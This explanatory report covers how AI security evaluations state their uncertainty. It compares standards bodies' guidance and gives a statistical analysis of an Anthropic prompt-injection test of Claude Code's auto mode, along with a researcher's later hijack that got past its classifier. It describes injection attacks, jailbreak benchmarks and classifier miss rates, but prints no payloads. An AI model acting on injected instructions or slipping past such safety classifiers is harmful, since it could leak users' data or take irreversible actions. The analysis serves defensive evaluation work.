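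For comparisons between models, the document says that scoring should always be the same, but that prompts may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. Injections may likewise fail on one model because they were written for another. An equivalent document for security would need to explain when testers should use the same attacks on every system and when they should instead give every attacker the same time and budget.

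When guidance leaves out interpretation, nobody has to explain what a reader can conclude from a result. Practice 3.3 of NIST's draft comes closest to requiring this, but it covers the wording of claims and doesn't set a maximum attack success rate for a given use. Whoever deploys the system should set that limit based on how much damage an attack could do.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has more legal weight. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the EU's AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act is binding and requires providers to evaluate these models, including through documented adversarial testing. Providers must show that they comply, either by signing the Code or by other means.

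Appendix 3 of the chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the network's document notes. Internal validity means that the result is correct for the test as run. The Code's glossary lists large enough samples and measurements of statistical significance and power among the ways to show it. External validity means that the result is evidence about behaviour outside the test. A company can support it by documenting how the test environment differs from real use. Reproducibility means that others can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

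These three requirements cover much of what can go wrong with a security figure. For example, a scorer that mistakes quoted refusals for successes reduces internal validity, and a suite of outdated attacks reduces external validity. But the Code only gives examples of evidence. It doesn't set a minimum number of attacks, a confidence level or a method for handling related tests, so two companies could both claim to comply with very different amounts of evidence.

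The Code is also of limited use to buyers. It deals with large-scale risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model, so it is unlikely to cover an email assistant that hides a deadline. Companies send the full report to the EU's AI Office but have to publish only a summary, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The public may therefore see a conclusion without the sample size behind it.

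### Decision rules in laboratory reports

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, is much older than the AI documents and applies to every kind of test. The current edition dates from 2017. The standard is voluntary, but accreditation bodies assess laboratories against it, and a contract or regulation can require an accredited laboratory.

The standard requires a testing laboratory to evaluate its measurement uncertainty, or to estimate it when the test method rules out a rigorous calculation. The report must include the uncertainty when it matters to the validity or use of the result, when the customer asks for it, or when it affects whether the item meets a specified limit. The report must also state that the results relate only to the items tested. For a hosted AI model, the item would be a particular version with particular settings, so the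 results would no longer apply if the provider changed either.

The standard's most useful idea for security claims is the decision rule, which sets out how a laboratory accounts for uncertainty when it declares a pass or fail. The laboratory has to document the rule, consider the risk of a wrong decision, and identify the rule in its report.

Suppose a contract requires an attack success rate of at most 2%, and the laboratory makes 1,000 independent attempts. The laboratory could pass any system whose observed rate is within the limit, which allows up to 20 successful attacks. It could instead require the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate to be below 2%, which allows at most 12.

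| True attack success rate | Chance of passing if the observed rate decides | Chance of passing if the upper bound decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99% | 79% |
| 2% | 56% | 4% |
| 2.5% | 18% | 0.3% |

Comparing the observed rate with the limit protects the vendor, because a good system almost always passes, but a system with a true rate of 2.5% also passes nearly one time in five. Comparing the upper bound with the limit is safer for the buyer, but it fails a system with half the permitted rate about one time in five. Either rule can be sensible, depending on how serious each mistake would be. A certificate marked only "passed" doesn't show which rule was used.

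ISO/IEC 17025 was designed for any test method, so it contains no advice on adaptive attackers, and a laboratory could competently run a narrow or outdated test suite. If the laboratory treats 500 variants of one template as independent when it calculates its interval, the decision rule will use the wrong uncertainty.

### ISO/IEC 42119, ETSI and MLCommons

ISO and IEC are also developing the 42119 series on testing AI. Part 2, a 2025 technical specification, outlines how to apply the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 software testing standards to AI systems. They have also worked on a part about red teaming. The series is voluntary unless a contract or law refers to it.

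The 29119 standards include a template for a final test report, with entries for departures from the plan, anything that held up the testing, and remaining risks. These entries would work well for recording the limits of a security test, such as that no one tried attacks hidden in images or that 15 attempts crashed. The template doesn't call for a confidence interval, which is less necessary in ordinary software testing because a program usually gives the same output for the same input.

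ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has published EN 304 223, a set of baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Developers have to test a system before releasing it, and operators have to test it before deploying it. The standard recommends using independent testers with relevant skills and sharing the developer's findings with operators. It is voluntary and, unlike NIST's draft, applies directly to security. But it doesn't specify how many attacks to run or how to express the uncertainty, so a company could meet the testing requirement with a few dozen attempts.

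MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium that runs AI benchmarks, instead supplies a test. In October 2025 it released an early version of a security benchmark for jailbreaks. The main measure is the "resilience gap", the difference in how safely a model responds to hazardous requests with and without a jailbreak. Vendors take part voluntarily.

A gap can be misleading without the two scores that produced it. If model A responds safely 99% of the time normally and 80% under attack, its gap is 19 points. If model B falls from 70% to 60%, its gap is only 10 points, although it is less safe than A in both conditions. The gap is also uncertain, because both scores vary by chance and a test that applies a handful of jailbreak methods to thousands of requests still includes only a handful of independent methods. The benchmark covers users who try to get forbidden content from a model, but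 not indirect prompt injection, where the user is the victim.

The documents compare as follows.

| Document | Status and force | Uncertainty | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft of January 2026; voluntary | Confidence intervals or standard errors | Qualified claims; focuses on capability |
| The Network's best practice | Published July 2026; voluntary | Standard errors or intervals; power analysis where possible | State what is covered and excluded; omits red-team tests |
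| EU Code, Appendix 3 | Published July 2025; voluntary to sign, but the AI Act is binding | Sample size, significance and power as examples of evidence | External validity; systemic risks only |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Published 2017; binding only through accreditation, contract or regulation | Must evaluate it; decision rule for pass or fail | Results relate only to the items tested |
| ISO/IEC 42119 | Part 2 published 2025; voluntary | No set requirement for an interval | Planning and documenting AI tests |
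| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published; voluntary | No set sample size or interval | Security testing before release and deployment |
| MLCommons jailbreak benchmark | Early version, October 2025; voluntary | The gap combines the uncertainty of two scores | Jailbreaks, not indirect injection |

The guidance from NIST and the network sets no minimum number of distinct attacks for a security claim, and neither does ISO/IEC 17025 or AMTSO's standard for product tests. A tester can still combine NIST's guidance on the interval and item-level results, the network's on the statement of exclusions and the data split, and the decision rule from ISO/IEC 17025.

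### How far practice follows

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information accompanies published AI results. The study combined about 102,000 results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, from leaderboards, test software and other public sources, and checked them against a reporting framework drawn from 52 papers on evaluation practice.

The check for whether someone else could rerun a test covered a few basic settings. An ordinary benchmark needed only two, the temperature and the maximum length of the model's reply. Even so, 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one required setting. Tests of agents also needed a plan and limits for the evaluation, and none of the results had these. Where a developer and an outside evaluator both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries included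 none of the basic settings, and the outside evaluators' entries included 16.6% of them on average.

Benchmarks had little documentation. The median benchmark scored 10.7% for completeness, equivalent to three of the scheme's 28 fields. No benchmark linked to a preregistration (a plan published before the test), which would help readers spot results that a company had selected afterwards.

These figures probably exaggerate how much evaluators leave out. A setting counts as missing if the evaluator never published it, but also if the software that collected the results failed to extract it from a paper or appendix. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching record in the database that supplies most of the documentation, so the median benchmark probably scored low because it had no record there. The distinction makes little difference to a buyer, since hard-to-find information is unlikely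 to affect a purchase.

Most of the AI tests in the collection are not about security. It also sets a lower standard than a security claim needs, because a result could pass the check for basic settings without a confidence interval, the number of attempts or any description of an attacker. Reuel and colleagues' way of organising results would still help with security figures. They attach every score to a full path, from the family of tests down to the exact metric, so that readers don't confuse results with similar names. An attack success rate for one attempt and a rate within 100 attempts would then have separate entries, even if both came from the same benchmark.

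They also show each record in two ways. Researchers see the missing settings by name, while other readers see a plain sentence, such as a warning that nobody documented how the model was prompted. The record of a security test could include a similar plain warning that the attackers were not allowed to adapt, which would partly address The Box Commons' concern about readers without technical training.

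Independent checks are rare, since 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had results from only one party. Several organisations had reported the same metric in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 94 of them (51.9%). Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold ignores sampling variation, which can be large. If two organisations test the same model on separate samples of 100 questions and its true score is 50%, their results will differ by more than five percentage points about 44% of the time. With 1,000 questions each, that happens about 2% of the time. Some of the 94 disagreements may therefore be due to chance, and readers would need the sample sizes to tell which.

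## A worked case of zero successes in 720 attempts

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Code, its coding agent, would soon run in "auto mode" by default for most subscribers. In this mode, the agent acts without asking the user to approve each action. Probes scan what the agent reads for injected instructions, and a classifier blocks actions that look destructive or irreversible. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change partly with a test in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded.

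### The test and its stated limits

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to run the test. The company ran 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each on every system. An attack counted as successful if, outside a test, it would have led to an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. Trajectory Labs tested three Claude models (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. It tested both agents with and without automated checks on their actions.

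| System | Mode | Attack success rate | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Claude models | Auto mode (checks on) | 0% | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Three Claude models | bypassPermissions (checks off) | 0.09% on average | 2 of 2,160 in total |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review (checks on) | 5.83% | 42 of 720 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full Access (checks off) | 19.03% | 137 of 720 |

The counts in the last three rows follow from the published percentages, assuming that the 0.09% average covers the same three Claude models.

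Anthropic states several limits, including that the attackers had tuned their attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model. Every model in the table therefore faced attacks designed for a different one. It is hard to tell which company this favours, because attacks tuned on one Claude model might work better on other Claude models, but Anthropic may also have fixed some of Opus 4.7's weaknesses in later models.

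Both agents controlled Chrome through the same thin layer of tools, which Trajectory Labs built, so the test left out the safeguards in the two companies' own browser extensions. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results as measuring the underlying model, not every safeguard a real deployment might have.

The tests used Claude Code v2.1.205 and Codex v0.144.5, the latest public versions on July 17. According to a footnote, OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review the week before Anthropic published, which could change the results. The 5.83% therefore described a version that OpenAI had already replaced. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its "max" reasoning setting, while the Claude models ran at "high".

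### How high the true rate could be

If all 720 attempts on one Claude model were independent, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its attack success rate would be 0.42%. But the ten runs of each scenario are correlated. If that correlation is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 720 attempts count as about 131 independent tests and the bound is 2.3%. If each of the 72 scenarios counts as one test, the bound is 4.1%. Pooling the three models gives 2,160 attempts, but they all used the same 72 scenarios, so that bound stays at 4.1%.

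An earlier test offers a rough guide to the correlation. Anthropic's July system card for Claude Opus 5 reports attacks on the model in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each and no added safeguards. About 48 attempts (3.70%) succeeded, all within 11 scenarios. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, about 40 would have had at least one success. The correlation was between about 0.36 and 0.83, depending on how the 48 successes were divided among the 11 scenarios. Those values give bounds of 1.7% and 3.5% for the Trajectory Labs test. The attacks and the set-up were different, so 4.1% remains the safer figure to quote.

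Because each scenario was run ten times without a success, 4.1% is also the upper bound on the share of similar scenarios in which an attacker would succeed at least once in ten attempts. Running each scenario only once, also without a success, would have given the same 4.1%, but only for an attacker with a single attempt.

Even the 4.1% bound assumes that the 72 scenarios are independent. If they were variations on 12 attack designs, and each design either always worked or never did, the bound would be 22%. Anthropic doesn't report the number of designs, how Trajectory Labs decided whether an attack had succeeded, or whether any runs crashed before the agent read the injection. If the scorer found only 90% of successes, the bound would rise from 4.1% to 4.5%.

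### Is GPT-5.6 Sol really more vulnerable?

If the 720 attempts were independent, the Wilson interval around GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.83% would be 4.3% to 7.8%, far above zero. The result of the exact paired test, which compares the two systems scenario by scenario, is less certain because it depends on how the 42 successes were spread across scenarios. Each scenario had ten attempts, so the successes could have come from as few as five scenarios or as many as 42. The Claude models had no successes, so every scenario where the systems differ favours Claude. With five such scenarios, the p-value is 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, but with 42 it is far below 0.001.

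The real number of scenarios with any successes is probably well above five. In the browser test from the Opus 5 system card, such scenarios averaged between 1.3 and 5.4 successes in ten attempts, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. At those rates, 42 successes would come from about 8 to 32 scenarios, and the p-value would be 0.008 or lower. This is only a guess, because the rates come from a different test on different models. Publishing the number of scenarios in which each system failed would have settled the question without revealing any of the attacks.

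The evidence for a difference is stronger with the checks switched off. The 137 successful attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol must have come from at least 14 scenarios, while two attempts succeeded against the Claude models combined. Even if both of those were against the same Claude model, in scenarios where GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attempt, the p-value would be 0.004. The difference is in the same direction on the Gray Swan benchmark, where Anthropic's Opus 5 system card reports single-attempt success rates of 0.2% against Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

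### How much of the zero is due to auto mode

The test is weak evidence that auto mode itself stopped any attacks, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. Anthropic presents the result under the heading "Auto mode reduces prompt injection risk". If auto mode had done nothing and the true attack success rate had stayed at 0.09%, a Claude model would have had about a 51% chance of resisting all 720 attempts, and there would have been about a 14% chance of all three models doing so. Both figures treat the attempts as independent.

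The system card has better evidence. In the 129 browser scenarios, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded at least once in 11 scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode (paired p = 0.001). For the older Opus 4.8, the number fell from 81 to one. Anthropic ran these tests in Claude Cowork rather than Claude Code, but enough attacks succeeded without safeguards to show that auto mode helps.

Other results in the August announcement show that the classifier misses some dangerous commands. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic's contractor replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed, so the difference is not due to which testers happened to take part.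 But a classifier's verdict depends on the command, and Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the study used. If it used only a few, the 89% could be much less precise than an estimate from 1,053 independent cases.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also tested the classifier directly with synthetic attacks. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic cautions that the 7% applies to attacks built to find the classifier's weaknesses, not to ordinary use.

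A classifier that misses 7% or 11% of dangerous actions can still be part of a system with no failures in 720 attempts, because the model rarely follows the injected instructions. If the model follows 0.09% of injections and the classifier misses 11% of the resulting actions, about one attack in 10,000 gets through. Multiplying these rates assumes that the two layers fail independently, but an attacker who can study both will look for an attack that gets past both.

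### A later attack that succeeded

The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger later tried three variants of a targeted attack that was not in the suite on Opus 5 in auto mode. Each variant succeeded in three or four of its five runs. Five runs give very wide 95% Wilson intervals, about 23% to 88% for three successes and 38% to 96% for four. Rehberger called the results representative of a motivated attack "but not comprehensive".

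According to Rehberger, Anthropic replied that the behaviour was working as designed, and that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, "not a security guarantee". The wording is Rehberger's paraphrase, and The Next Web found no public response from Anthropic. Rehberger advises running coding agents in an isolated environment with limited network access.

Both results can be correct because the tests measured different things. Trajectory Labs measured how often a fixed set of attacks, tuned against an older model, worked on newer ones. Rehberger developed an attack for the current product and then measured how reliably it worked, so the success rate excludes any earlier versions that failed. A success rate of 60% or 80% for that attack doesn't contradict an upper bound of 4.1%, because the bound covers only attacks like those in the fixed set.

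The later finding limits what anyone can conclude about attacks in general. If only one real attack in 100 were of this kind and such attacks succeeded 70% of the time, they would add 0.7 percentage points to the overall attack success rate, which is more than the 0.42% bound from treating all 720 attempts as independent. Rehberger's rate is the relevant one for an attacker who uses only this kind of attack.

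### From the headline to a qualified claim

Anthropic opens its account of the test by saying that, with auto mode enabled, "no attack in an independent evaluation was successful against any of ...". "Any of our models" means the three that Trajectory Labs tested. The evaluation was independent in that an outside company ran it with hidden scenarios, but Anthropic paid for it, as it says two paragraphs later. Anthropic also mentions the tuning against Opus 4.7 and the shared browser integration later, and gives the software versions in a footnote.

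Anthropic claims more broadly in the announcement that auto mode "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure. The injection test had no manual review to compare with, so it cannot support that claim. Near the end, Anthropic says that auto mode does not eliminate risk and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Public discussion paid more attention to the zero than to the limits. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as the announcement, quotes Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar as saying the company should have called its article "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison uses "lethal trifecta" to describe the dangerous combination of an agent's access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and ability to send information out. He accepts that auto mode is better than asking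 people to approve every step, but wants more independent confirmation of the injection result. He also doubts that any version of auto mode could stop certain attacks through third-party software packages.

Anthropic had warned about results of this type in July, writing in the Opus 5 system card that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security". The Trajectory Labs scenarios were new to Anthropic, but the attackers did not adapt them to the models in the results.

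A qualified claim, of the kind NIST's draft Practice 3.3 calls for, could read:

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code v2.1.205 with auto mode on. Trajectory Labs ran 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios, which Anthropic had not seen, ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If the scenarios are independent, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound is 4.1% for the share of similar scenarios in which an attacker would succeed within ten attempts. The attackers had tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to Opus 5. The test used Trajectory Labs' browser integration and did not include the safeguards in Anthropic's browser integration. The test does not measure resistance to attacks designed for this system, and a researcher has since reported such an attack that succeeded in most of a small number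 of runs.

The claim names the client so that readers know who had an interest in a good result. The words "had not seen" rule out training or tuning on these scenarios. Giving 72 and ten as well as 720 keeps readers from mistaking the repeats for 720 different attacks. The claim names one model because a bound for Opus 5 may not hold for Fable 5 or Sonnet 5. It also names the version and mode because an update to either could change the result.

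The upper bound shows readers the highest rate that the data allow, so that they don't assume the rate is zero, and "within ten attempts" specifies how persistent an attacker the bound covers. "If the scenarios are independent" is needed because the bound could be higher if the scenarios share a few designs. The sentence about Opus 4.7 matters most for a buyer who expects determined attackers, because without it "had not seen" could suggest that the attackers had tried to beat Opus 5 and failed. The browser sentence makes clear to customers who use Anthropic's own extension that their set-up was not the one tested. The last sentence keeps readers from assuming that the zero result applies to new attacks, and gives a known example of one that worked.

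The claim is too long for a headline, but a headline could include the most important limit: "No injection succeeded in 72 unseen scenarios tuned against an older model."
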